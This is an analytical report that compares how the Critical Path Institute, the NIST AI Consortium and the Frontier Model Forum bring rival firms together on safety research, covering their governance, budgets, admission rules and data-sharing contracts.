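# The NIST AI Consortium and the Frontier Model Forum Compared With the Critical Path Institute

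## Three bodies that bring rivals together on safety research

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) is a US nonprofit, founded in 2005, that runs research consortia in which competing drug companies pool safety methods and data with advice from regulators. Two younger bodies attempt something similar for artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, runs the NIST AI Consortium, which it launched in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). Four leading AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit association, in 2023 to work on the safety and security of their most capable models.

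All three bodies address a problem that is easiest to see in drug development. Suppose a company's toxicologists notice that a certain protein turns up in rats' urine shortly before a drug damages the kidneys. Such a measurable sign is called a biomarker, and a good one lets the company drop a harmful drug before any human takes it. But the company gains little by publishing the discovery. Rivals get the test for free, and the supporting data may reveal which of the company's compounds failed. The regulator still can't rely on the test, because only its inventor has checked that it works.

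The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made that last complaint openly in March 2006. In an announcement carried by Drug Discovery Online as *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), the agency said that the safety tests each company had developed for itself were "of limited value" to it because no independent party had validated them. A single firm cannot fix this alone, because its test needs confirmation by a second laboratory, and many of the laboratories able to provide it belong to competitors. So each firm keeps its own test, the industry pays for the same discovery repeatedly, and the FDA continues to rely on the old methods.

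AI developers are in a similar position. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, or structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations measure whether the model could help a user build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A developer that published these tests in full would give its work to rivals and might teach malicious users what to avoid, and outsiders would still have only the developer's word that the tests measure what they should. AI developers have less incentive than drug companies to develop shared methods, however, because federal law does not require them to get a model approved before release. A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a test that the FDA accepts is worth money.

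### Precompetitive work, conveners and legal forms

Work is precompetitive when its results help every firm in a field and rivals can cooperate on it without giving up what they compete on. For example, drug companies can work together on a test for kidney damage while still competing on the molecules they hope to sell. C-Path and NIST both keep their work precompetitive by staying away from individual products. According to C-Path's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the institute does not discuss any single product under development with companies or regulators. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* includes a fixed text for members to use when describing their membership in public, which states that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products" under the consortium.

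Safety research is probably harder to separate from competitive work in AI than in toxicology. A good test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is also a fairly good test of how well it writes software, which developers compete on.

A neutral convener is a body that brings rivals and regulators together, holds what they share and manages the project, but that none of them controls. C-Path calls itself an "independent, neutral third party", and in 2006 its president, Raymond Woosley, described what it offered industry and the FDA as "neutral ground". The other two bodies fit the definition less well, because NIST is part of the federal government and representatives of the member firms make up the FMF's board.

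The legal forms also differ. C-Path is a 501(c)(3) organization and the FMF is a 501(c)(6). These names refer to the paragraphs of the US tax code that exempt each type of nonprofit from income tax. A 501(c)(3) public charity must serve a purpose such as science, education or charity, draws its support from a broad base, and can offer its donors a tax deduction. A 501(c)(6) is a business association whose legal purpose is to advance the common interests of a line of business. It may lobby without the limits on charities, although the FMF states that it does no lobbying.

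The NIST consortium has neither form, because it is not a separate organization. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. A CRADA allows a US federal laboratory to do joint research with outside parties. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay its partners. NIST can make other arrangements for organizations that cannot legally sign a CRADA.

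### C-Path and the FDA's Critical Path Initiative

C-Path grew out of concern about productivity more than safety. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* (Mahajan and Gupta, 2010) reports the figures that alarmed the FDA. Between 1994 and 2004, worldwide spending on drug research rose by about 70%, while the number of new molecular entities (roughly, drugs with a new active ingredient) fell by 40%. Investment per successful launch rose from $1.1 billion in the late 1990s to $1.7 billion in 2000–2002. A compound that entered its first human trials, after years of laboratory screening, had about an 8% chance of reaching the market.

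In 2004 the FDA responded with a white paper that began its Critical Path Initiative. The "critical path" runs from the first preclinical studies, in the laboratory and in animals, to the drug's launch. In Mahajan and Gupta's account of the argument, the cost of discovering compounds had stayed roughly level, and most of the increase in spending was going into this later stage, where developers often had to judge new compounds with 20th-century methods. The FDA wanted better animal and computer models, better ways to run trials, and biomarkers for both safety and effectiveness.

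The FDA could ask for such tools, but much of the raw material was in company files, and C-Path's job was to get it out. The institute opened in Tucson, Arizona, in 2005 with three founding partners: the FDA, the University of Arizona, and SRI International, a nonprofit research institute. That year, C-Path and the FDA also agreed to a memorandum of understanding, which recorded how they intended to work together.

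The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC) followed in March 2006. The FDA announced it at the same press conference as its Critical Path Opportunities List, a set of 76 research priorities, and Woosley called the consortium the first of many projects. Eight drug companies joined: Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Schering-Plough. SRI also took part. The FDA described a plan to address the problem of unconfirmed tests. Each company would disclose the details of its methods for particular kinds of safety test, and another member would then try a method to see whether it got the same results. C-Path would collect and summarize the comparisons and submit them to the FDA. The methods that the FDA found reliable would become the basis for its guidelines on which safety tests companies should use.

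The FDA was a founding partner of C-Path, but it only advised the PSTC and was not a member. It could therefore tell the companies early on what sort of evidence would persuade it, while remaining free to reject whatever they produced.

C-Path has since expanded well beyond toxicology. It now lists collaborations on 17 diseases or groups of conditions, from tuberculosis to Parkinson's disease, and has a European subsidiary in Amsterdam.

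### The NIST consortium, from AI safety to measurement and adoption

On November 1, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, US officials announced a new US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The next day, NIST published its call for consortium members in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIST (2023) described the consortium as a core element of the institute and a "convening space" where members would exchange information and run shared research projects. The institute and the consortium were both part of the response to President Biden's executive order on AI, which had given NIST many tasks.

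NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium launched publicly that February with more than 200 members drawn from AI companies and their customers, universities, government and civil society. NIST listed their first tasks as developing guidelines for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking synthetic content. Membership later passed 280.

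There is little public record after that. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the parent institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. The administration's AI Action Plan of the same year gave the consortium the new task of helping to build a measurement science that would promote the development of AI. NIST carried this out on May 29, 2026, by renaming the consortium, widening its scope and opening it to new members. The announcement does not mention CAISI, which is a separate unit with its own staff and is responsible for assessing new models.

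FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called this the first news of the consortium "in some time" and reported that NIST had shared no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. According to NIST's FAQ, work began in January 2024 and activities are expected to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. This implies that work had stopped or slowed to very little, but the FAQ doesn't give a date for the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell exactly how long the consortium was idle. Almost 28 months passed without public results between the consortium's launch and its renaming, and the planned restart comes 30 months after the launch. The lack of public records and results is hard to reconcile with NIST's earlier promise that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

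Members may still have been working during the silence, and NIST itself certainly was. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes a comment, dated September 12, 2025, on NIST's outline for a standard on AI testing. One of the reorganized consortium's task groups now works on the same subject.

The consortium has six task groups:

- The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft group works on how to tell whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. A zero draft is a preliminary text of a standard that NIST prepares with outside input and hands to private standards bodies.
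- The Annotation for AI Risks & Validity group supports a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in a NIST program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA).
- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and decides which matter most.
- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
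- The AI Documentation Cards group prepares standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium, shares findings on how to measure and evaluate AI in those two fields.

So a good deal of risk work continued after the word "safety" was dropped, but the purpose around it changed. NIST's announcement emphasizes measurement, innovation and adoption, and lists promoting US-developed AI technology among the consortium's efforts. The call for members changed in the same direction. In 2023 NIST asked for models and data that would help enable "safe and trustworthy AI systems", and the kinds of expertise it sought included responsible AI and human-AI teaming. Neither is on the list that NIST published in October 2026, which includes security vulnerabilities, workforce skills and psychometrics.

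C-Path exists to speed up development, so a turn toward innovation does not in itself make the NIST consortium less like it. But C-Path's members were trying to satisfy a regulator that would refuse a faster test unless it was also reliable, and the consortium has nobody in that role.

It is hard to tell what the consortium has done since August 2026. NIST's membership page, updated on October 20, lists no meetings or results, and according to the page, only members receive the complete list of activities. Members are unlikely to provide this information, because the amended CRADA lets them publicly describe the consortium only in words NIST has approved, and NIST asks to review any op-ed before it appears. Existing members had to sign the amendment to stay in. The October page doesn't give the number who did, so the size of the new consortium is unclear, and the figure of 280 applies only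 to the old one.

On its October page, NIST now invites organizations to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence", but the consortium still studies the same systems. The new term comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on websites and in official letters and reports, and that it defined the new term using the existing legal definition of the old one. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also notes that legal definitions are unchanged for now. The page is still titled "NIST AI Consortium".

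CAISI went through a more serious upheaval in the same months. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A company deciding how much to share with the government's AI experts therefore has less basis for that decision than it had in 2024, though none of this is direct evidence about the consortium.

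### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023, three months before NIST's call for members. They announced an executive director that October, and Chris Meserole now holds the post. Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024.

The FMF has set itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, government, academia and civil society share information. Its focus is narrower than NIST's, as it deals mainly with large risks to public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. A NIST-style project on documentation templates would fall within its focus only to the extent that it helped address risks of that scale.

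Of the two AI bodies, the FMF looks more like the PSTC of 2006, when a handful of large competitors worked together on a small set of technical questions. The FMF's members build the most capable models, so they hold the private findings that matter most. But C-Path hosted the PSTC and has no drug to sell, so an outsider who doubts a joint finding by six drug companies can ask C-Path about it. The FMF's members host their own meetings, and its structure includes no comparable third party.

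The two AI bodies also overlap, because the FMF joined the NIST consortium as a founding member on February 8, 2024. The developers therefore had a place in a group of hundreds of organizations as well as in their own smaller one. The FMF kept publishing through the consortium's quiet period, most recently in July 2026. However, its founders do not seem to think it is the only organization they need. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that three of them plan a separate body to set standards for testing models before release.

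### The three bodies side by side

| | C-Path | NIST AI Consortium | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(3) public charity | No separate entity; members sign CRADAs with NIST | 501(c)(6) business association |
| Year | 2005 (PSTC: 2006) | Call for members 2023, launch 2024, new name 2026 | 2023 |
| Members | Drug companies, universities, patient groups and other nonprofits, with regulators taking part | More than 280 organizations before the renaming | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 |
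| Convener | C-Path itself | NIST, a federal agency | FMF staff, under a board from the member firms |
| Stated purpose | Speed up the development of better treatments | Build a measurement science that promotes the development and use of AI | Advance the safety and security of frontier AI |

Neither NIST's 2023 call nor the FMF's description of itself mentions C-Path, so shared features don't prove that either body borrowed from it. The founders also had different purposes. C-Path brings companies' methods to a regulator that can act on them, the NIST consortium prepares measurements and draft standards for anyone who wants them, and the FMF helps a few developers agree on how to handle their most dangerous models. Ranking the three would make little sense. If an AI body lacks a feature of C-Path, that is a defect only if the body needs the feature for its own purpose.

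## Choosing who runs the body, who pays and who may join

A company will hand over an embarrassing test result only if it trusts the recipient. C-Path tries to earn that trust by acting as a "neutral convener" between regulators and companies. Any organization can call itself neutral, so a company deciding whether to join needs questions whose answers it can check: who appoints the manager and who can remove them, who sets the agenda, who settles disputes, who pays, and whether the convener has a stake in any product its work affects. C-Path does better on these questions than either AI body, though it doesn't have a clean record on all of them.

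### Who controls the manager and the agenda

C-Path's chief executive works under a board of directors that elects its own chair. C-Path (2026) announced that the board had chosen Karen Bernstein, a co-founder of the biotechnology publication BioCentury, as chair in July 2026. C-Path ties the make-up of the board to its role as a neutral third party. The directors listed in C-Path's *Meet the Team* include chief executives of small biotechnology firms, investors, a Harvard health economist, the president of a patient group for Friedreich's ataxia (a rare nerve disease), and a former chair of the committee that assesses medicines for the European Union. None of the directors works for the FDA or a large drug company, though several once did.

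C-Path lists two "FDA advisors" to its board. Janet Woodcock ran the agency's drug center for many years, and ShaAvhrée Buckman-Garner has directed one of that center's offices. Two other advisers come from industry. None of the four is a director, so the FDA's role at the top of C-Path is advisory, much as it was in the PSTC.

The individual consortia work differently. Klaus Romero, now C-Path's chief executive, told Medical Device Tech that projects start with outsiders, who brought C-Path about eight requests per quarter. C-Path checked whether each project met a real need, whether existing or future data could solve the problem, and whether those data could feasibly be combined. If members were also willing to fund the work, C-Path brought the FDA, companies and patients into one group. Eight requests per quarter is about 32 a year, more than the 26 consortia and programs C-Path now runs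 after 20 years, so it must turn most requests away.

C-Path decides which projects go ahead, but once a consortium exists, its paying members govern it and C-Path helps them reach consensus. This is probably the weakest part of C-Path's claim to neutrality. A group of companies could steer a consortium toward a question whose answer would suit them all, and C-Path's independent board might not notice. The main protection is that the companies want the FDA to accept the result, and the FDA can refuse.

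At the NIST AI Consortium, the rules give NIST's consortium manager final authority over the consortium's groups and their decisions, and steering committees can only advise. This settles disputes and prevents any company from getting its way by outvoting or outspending another. But members have no say in choosing the manager, and NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so its priorities can change with the administration, as they did when the consortium was renamed.

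Competing companies run the FMF through an operating board of their representatives, which oversees the executive director. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one from each member firm. The directors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI work in policy or public affairs. Microsoft's director is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's comes from its cloud business. None of the six has a job title in safety research or testing.

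People in these jobs can, for example, commit their companies to a common position on what a safety framework should contain, but they are less able to judge whether a rival's test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons is any good. The FMF has expert working groups for that, including one in which the companies' specialists meet outside biosafety experts.

The FMF's public description of its governance doesn't cover how the board votes or settles disagreements, but the formal rule may not matter much. Participation is voluntary, each member pays a sixth of the budget on average, and a firm that strongly opposed a publication could threaten to leave. The FMF can therefore probably publish only what all six companies will accept.

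The last of the five questions is about stakes in products. Every FMF director works for a company that sells AI. NIST sells none and has no obvious reason to prefer one company's model to another's, but it now has the job of promoting US-developed AI, which gives it an interest in the success of the US industry. That could matter to foreign members such as Cohere, a Canadian developer.

C-Path has no drug of its own, but one of its programs gave about $2.5 million in 2025 to academic teams working on particular treatments, according to its *Annual Report* (2025). The largest grant, of $1 million, went to a project on type 1 diabetes, and C-Path also runs a consortium on that disease. A company with a competing treatment might reasonably ask how C-Path keeps the grants and the consortium apart. C-Path has a conflict-of-interest policy and a separate policy on its role as a neutral convener.

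### The Frontier Model Forum's advisory board

The FMF's founders originally planned to give outsiders a role. When the forum launched in July 2023, its *Our purpose* promised an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities. That October, the FMF's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeated the promise with the same timetable. In 2024 the FMF was still describing a future "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society, but the board would now only "inform" its work.

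The description that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was using in September 2026 no longer mentions an advisory board. The annual report does not mention one either, and it names the directors but no advisers. There is no public record of anyone joining the board or of it meeting, so it most likely never existed. Neither document explains the change. In the same period, the FMF also removed the word "independent" from its aim of advancing safety research.

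An advisory board cannot outvote anyone, and companies sometimes appoint distinguished advisers and then ignore them. The outside biosafety experts in the FMF's working groups may well have more effect on its technical documents than an eminent panel would have had. But specialists in a working group usually answer the questions the group puts to them. Advisers responsible for strategy, a role nobody outside the six companies now has, could have asked why the FMF was working on one risk and not another, and could have resigned in public if they disliked the answer.

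The lack of outsiders also makes it harder to assess the FMF's statement that it does no lobbying. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members…*, quoted Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, who counts any attempt by an organization to influence policymaking as potential lobbying. By that standard, the FMF's comments on NIST's draft standards might qualify, though lobbying law is generally narrower. Fagan held policymakers responsible for resisting undue influence, and expected them to treat the FMF cautiously while using its knowledge. That seems sensible, but it is hard to do when the companies know far more about their models than the officials do. If the FMF had independent advisers, officials could consult them as well.

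### Budgets and fees

C-Path is by far the richest of the three bodies. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, it received $20.7 million from the FDA and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and $27.3 million from non-government sources, according to its *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025). The federal share was 43%. C-Path's FAQ and its July 2026 press release still give an earlier year's split, in which federal money was $23.7 million, or 56% of a total of about $42.6 million.

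The rest comes from fees and from foundations such as the Gates Foundation and the Michael J. Fox Foundation. C-Path's annual report lists a slightly lower total income for the 2025 fiscal year, $46.9 million. Fees from the members who govern the consortia made up at most $11.9 million of that, or about a quarter.

The FMF had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025, all from its member firms. The AI Safety Fund, which it now manages, is separate and includes philanthropic money. Members of the NIST consortium pay $1,000 a year each. These fees would have brought in at most $280,000 a year with 280 members, and at most about $190,000 with the roughly 190 members on the current list.

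| | C-Path | NIST AI Consortium | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest annual income | $48.1 million | Up to about $190,000 in fees; NIST's own spending is extra | $3 million |
| Largest payer | FDA and HHS (43%) | US government | The six member firms |
| Lines of work | 26 consortia and programs | 6 task groups | 4 workstreams |
| Average income for each | About $1.8 million | About $32,000 in fees | $750,000 |

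C-Path's income is 16 times the FMF's, but C-Path covers many more subjects, so its income per line of work is only about two and a half times the FMF's. The FMF also spent more than a third of its budget on administration in both years. The rest can pay for a small staff that organizes meetings and drafts reports, but probably not for a laboratory that checks the members' tests. C-Path, by contrast, has more than 160 employees, including its own data scientists.

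The NIST figure is the least informative of the three because it leaves out the salaries of the NIST staff who do much of the work. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that the source of funding for NIST's AI safety work was unclear. NIST's total budget was just over $1.6 billion, it had about 3,400 staff, and a group of senators had asked for $10 million to help set up the AI Safety Institute. It is still unknown how much of NIST's money reaches the consortium.

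The size of a fee also affects who has influence. A member that pays $1,000 gains no leverage over NIST, and few organizations would struggle to pay that amount. An FMF member pays $500,000 on average, so its departure would noticeably reduce the budget. Yet half a million dollars is a tiny sum for Google or Microsoft. If the FMF has too few staff to check its members' work, the members could afford to fund more.

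### Whether a regulator's money makes C-Path partial

A drug company might object that a convener that gets so much of its money from a regulator isn't neutral. The FDA could hurt C-Path by withdrawing its funding. C-Path had $7.9 million in undesignated net assets in 2025, enough to replace the federal money for less than five months.

It's harder to see why the FDA would use this power against a company. The FDA has no drug of its own to protect, and companies come to C-Path partly to learn what evidence the FDA will accept, so a convener that knows the agency's thinking is more useful to them. The FDA can influence which subjects C-Path works on, since grants usually come with a purpose. For example, C-Path announced in October 2026 that a federal investment had launched a national facility for drug development tools that don't rely on animals. On the same day, it welcomed a new member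 to its own coalition on such methods. But C-Path may already have had some expertise in this work, and that may have influenced the government's decision to fund it.

The more serious worry is that the FDA might go easy on C-Path. When C-Path submits a method, the FDA has to judge work it helped pay for, and the people involved often know each other. For instance, AZBio reported that Robert Califf, who has served as FDA commissioner, has also been a C-Path director. AZBio's *C-Path European Nonprofit Established in Amsterdam* also lists a statement C-Path's chair issued when the Senate confirmed Califf in February 2022.

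C-Path's funding notice responds to this concern by stating that its contents are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent the FDA's views or its endorsement. A disclaimer like this proves very little. C-Path's refusal to discuss individual products is a much better answer, because an FDA official who was too kind to C-Path would not be favoring one company over its rivals if C-Path never argues for a particular drug.

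This answer secures only neutrality among companies. If the FDA accepted a weak safety test, every drug company could use it, and the harm would fall on patients. C-Path cannot rule that out through its choice of directors. Patients' protection has to come from the FDA's own review of the evidence and from outsiders' ability to see what the FDA relied on.

Another drawback of government money is that it can disappear. Citeline's *Critical Path Institute's New Business Model* describes an earlier period when government funding was drying up. Carolyn Compton, who had become C-Path's chief executive after its founder retired, changed the funding rules so that fees from large drug companies could cover overhead. A body that loses one dominant payer may become more dependent on another with its own interests.

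Something similar could be happening now. In late March 2025 the Trump administration began mass layoffs at the health agencies, and Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the HHS workforce would shrink from 82,000 to 62,000. That July, according to BioSpace's *FDA Layoffs, 200 Rejection Letters, User Fees and Priority Vouchers*, up to 3,500 FDA employees received final notices. C-Path's federal income in fiscal year 2025 was $3.0 million below the earlier figure it still quotes, but C-Path grew overall because its non-government income was $8.5 million higher.

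The layoffs can explain little of that change, because the fiscal year ended only three months after they began. C-Path's accounts for the following year will be a better test. Losing FDA scientists may matter more than losing money, because C-Path relies on the scientists to attend meetings and comment on plans, and foundations can't provide a regulator's opinion.

On balance, the objection shows that the source of a body's money is a poor test of neutrality by itself. The FDA pays for almost half of C-Path's work but has no seat on its board. The FMF's funders hold every seat on its board. At the NIST consortium, the government pays most of the cost, chooses the manager and makes the final decisions. For someone designing a new body, whether the largest funder can also dismiss the manager matters more than whether a regulator contributes money.

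### Rules for admission

The FMF has three criteria for members. A firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier AI models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record of safety, which it can demonstrate through documentation, review processes and research. It must also clearly intend to contribute to the FMF.

For this purpose, the FMF defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model released in December 2026 would only have to beat models that were already in wide use in December 2025, so a developer can be almost a year behind the leader and still qualify. The FMF chose a definition broader than the current state of the art because it wanted to include more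 firms.

Despite this, the FMF has only six members. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is absent, and so are the French developer Mistral and all Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The FMF doesn't publish a list of applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected any of these companies or they never applied.

The requirement for a safety record is reasonable for a group whose members discuss dangerous capabilities, because a careless member could leak what it heard. But it tends to exclude the developers with the weakest safety practices, whose models may most need better tests. Drug regulation partly avoids this problem, because a company that stays out of the PSTC still has to satisfy the FDA and can use any test that the FDA has accepted.

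The NIST consortium takes almost the opposite approach, inviting any organization, including foreign ones, that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST screens applicants and then selects among those with complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis. In 2023 it planned to stop taking letters once it had chosen the members (Federal Register, 2023), but the new call has no deadline. NIST will not treat anything in the letters as proprietary, so applicants should leave secrets out.

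NIST is much stricter about people than about organizations. Nobody can join as an individual. A member's agreement must name every employee who takes part, even someone who helps informally or for a short time, and a new employee cannot take part until NIST has completed an amendment. This is slow, but it lets NIST know exactly who has had access to the consortium's work. NIST also reserves the right to form smaller groups for national-security research. These groups will have additional security requirements, and NIST alone will decide who may take part, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

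NIST admits members first come, first served, so it doesn't have to defend its choices, but this rule doesn't keep the membership balanced. NIST's member list, updated on October 20, 2026, has about 190 entries, some of them parts of the same university. It includes all six FMF companies, the FMF itself, SpaceXAI, Apple, Nvidia and Cohere. It also includes banks, law firms, consultancies, a farm-machinery maker and the New York Public Library.

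The new list differs a good deal from the first, which NIST published in February 2024. It no longer includes Hugging Face, EleutherAI or the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, all important in open AI research. Stanford and Princeton are also gone, as are the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the civil-rights group UnidosUS. The new list adds Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

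Some of the organizations that left may have refused the amended agreement, while others may have closed, lost interest or failed to return the paperwork. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology are still members, and Black in AI appears only on the newer list. Whatever the reasons for the departures, a consortium that writes evaluation methods now has less access to people who build and study open models.

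The two lists also have a small connection to C-Path. SRI International, one of C-Path's founding partners, appears on both. Pfizer, a founding member of the PSTC, was on the first, and Merck, another founding member, is on the second. NIST could ask its own members how drug companies managed to cooperate.

C-Path's membership rules vary by consortium, but members are usually companies, academics and patient groups, and regulators also take part. C-Path relies on the patient groups to help select meaningful endpoints, the outcomes used to judge whether a drug works in a trial. A new drug may slow a disease by some measure that matters to a company but makes no difference to daily life, and patients are well placed to point that out. The FMF has no comparable members. The NIST consortium has some civil-society groups that could play this role, but NIST's rules do not guarantee them a place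 in any task group.

### Breadth and candor

Every new member brings knowledge that the others lack, but also makes them a little more careful about what they say. A developer that discovered a simple way around its own safeguards might tell five competitors, because their models probably have the same weakness and they could embarrass themselves by leaking the news. It would be much less willing to tell 190 organizations, including its customers, its critics and consultants who work for its rivals.

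The members of a small group may share the same blind spots and interests. All six FMF companies would benefit from a standard that was cheap to meet. They could agree on one in good faith if their specialists all believed current practice was good enough because it was what they knew. A skeptical academic or a competitor that had solved the problem differently would be useful at that point.

C-Path deals with this by running many fairly small groups inside a large organization. More than 1,600 people take part in its work, or about 60 for each of its 26 consortia and programs. A company can discuss kidney damage with the people who study kidneys without having to trust the hundreds who work on Parkinson's disease or tuberculosis. The smaller groups already include academics and patient organizations, so the companies can't easily settle everything among themselves first.

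NIST's task groups could work in a similar way. If members divided evenly among the six groups, each would have about 32 organizations, though many members will want to join more than one. Even 32 is a large audience for a company's private findings. The national-security groups may be better suited to frank discussion, but NIST will choose their members itself and may leave out the independent critics.

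The FMF seemed to think the larger consortium complemented its own work. In its *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, Chris Meserole called ongoing collaboration between government, civil society and industry "critical" to making AI systems safe. In principle, the developers could speak frankly among themselves and then bring their conclusions to NIST's broader membership. But nobody connects the two groups as C-Path's staff connect the PSTC's companies with the FDA, so each developer must decide which findings to share outside the FMF.

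## Getting rival companies to share private data and findings

A developer that learns how users can get past one of its model's safeguards could make the public safer by telling its competitors, who could then check their own models. But the developer would face nearly all the drawbacks of disclosure, while its competitors would get much of the benefit. A sharing contract has to reduce those drawbacks, and the three bodies do this in very different ways.

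### Why companies withhold safety findings

A company that tells its rivals about a flaw in one of its safeguards takes commercial and legal risks. A useful account of the flaw may reveal how the safeguard works, and the test data may reveal what an unreleased model can do. A leak would also embarrass the company, because customers would learn that a product already on sale is weaker than its maker had implied. The message warning rivals also records the date by which the company knew of the flaw, and a plaintiff's lawyers might later obtain that message.

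The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. Drug companies have similar concerns. *Legal Considerations, Challenges and Solutions for Data Collaboration in the Pre-Competitive Setting*, by Dayanim, Liwski and colleagues, lists worries about competitive advantage, misuse of the data, control over how far the data spread, and privacy rules that differ between countries. The group included a lawyer in private practice, C-Path staff and a Merck executive, so its list probably reflects real negotiations.

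Misuse of shared information is a much bigger problem in AI than in drug development. If a rival leaks a company's data on kidney damage in rats, the company suffers, but nobody can use the data to hurt anyone. If a working method of getting past a model's safeguards leaks, anyone who wants to do harm with the model can use it immediately.

AI findings also go out of date sooner. A ten-year-old kidney study is still useful because human kidneys work the same way now, but an attack on an AI model may stop working when the developer replaces the model a few months later. An AI body therefore has to share findings faster than C-Path does, but it also has to check recipients more carefully, which takes time.

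### C-Path's contracts with data owners and users

C-Path signs separate agreements with the company that owns a data set and the researcher who wants to use it. The owner signs a data contribution agreement, which sets out who may see the data, which parts they may see, and from what date. The user promises in a data use agreement to respect those limits. A company can therefore let a rival use its data without negotiating with that rival.

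The data owner and C-Path must complete C-Path's *Data Contribution Agreement* (2017) before the owner transfers any data. According to Dayanim and colleagues, the owner first confirms that it has the right to share the data, that the patients' consent covers further research, and that it has anonymized the data. It also supplies a non-confidential description of the data set's contents.

The owner then decides whether to share all or part of the data, and whether to share it with every user, certain organizations or only one. A clinical trial usually has an active arm, whose patients receive the new drug, and a control arm, whose patients receive a placebo or the standard treatment. A company can share data from only the control arm. Researchers can then study how a biomarker behaves in people who haven't taken the drug, without learning whether the drug works.

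C-Path's kidney-biomarker repository, which the FDA and the PSTC fund, uses this division. C-Path's *Biomarker Data Repository (BmDR) Technical Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) lists control-arm data from human trials and both control-arm and treatment-arm data from nonclinical studies among the data the repository accepts. The repository also accepts data that companies have already submitted to the FDA.

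The owner can also delay access. Dayanim and colleagues describe delays that last until a regulator rules on the drug, until the owner finishes or publishes its main analysis, or until a fixed date. This lets a company promise its data while the drug is still in trials and release them once they can no longer help a competitor much.

Finally, the owner can choose to have the names of the company, the study and the drug hidden from the C-Path users who see the data. On C-Path's platform for rare diseases, users who publish results have to thank the data owners by name.

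C-Path would prefer owners not to restrict access at all, according to C-Path's *Q&A* (2021), but it negotiates the terms of each data set separately. C-Path's *Data Governance* (2022) sorts the results into three levels of access to the individual patients' records on the rare-disease platform:

- Any user who has logged in and accepted the data use agreement can see the records.
- A user can see the records only after a committee has approved a research plan.
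- Outside users can never see the records, only a description of the data set and perhaps the results of earlier analyses.

Even at the most restrictive level, a company can help answer a question that its rivals also have without giving them access to its data. In the kidney repository, C-Path summarizes analyses of data sets shared at this level in a quarterly newsletter.

The rare-disease platform's committee has five members, including patient advocates, and aims to answer data requests within two weeks. Some data owners insist on approving each request themselves. If an owner's reviewer doesn't respond within two weeks, C-Path assumes approval, so a company can't appear to share its data while blocking every request by ignoring it.

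According to Dayanim and colleagues, the main promises users make in return are not to try to identify patients, not to use or disclose the data beyond the purpose in their application, and not to patent what they develop from it. The ban on patents isn't universal, because under C-Path's *Data Use Agreement* (2022) for rare diseases, users own their results and license them to the data owner. That agreement also lets a user share data with a contractor only if the research plan names the contractor and the contractor accepts equally strict terms.

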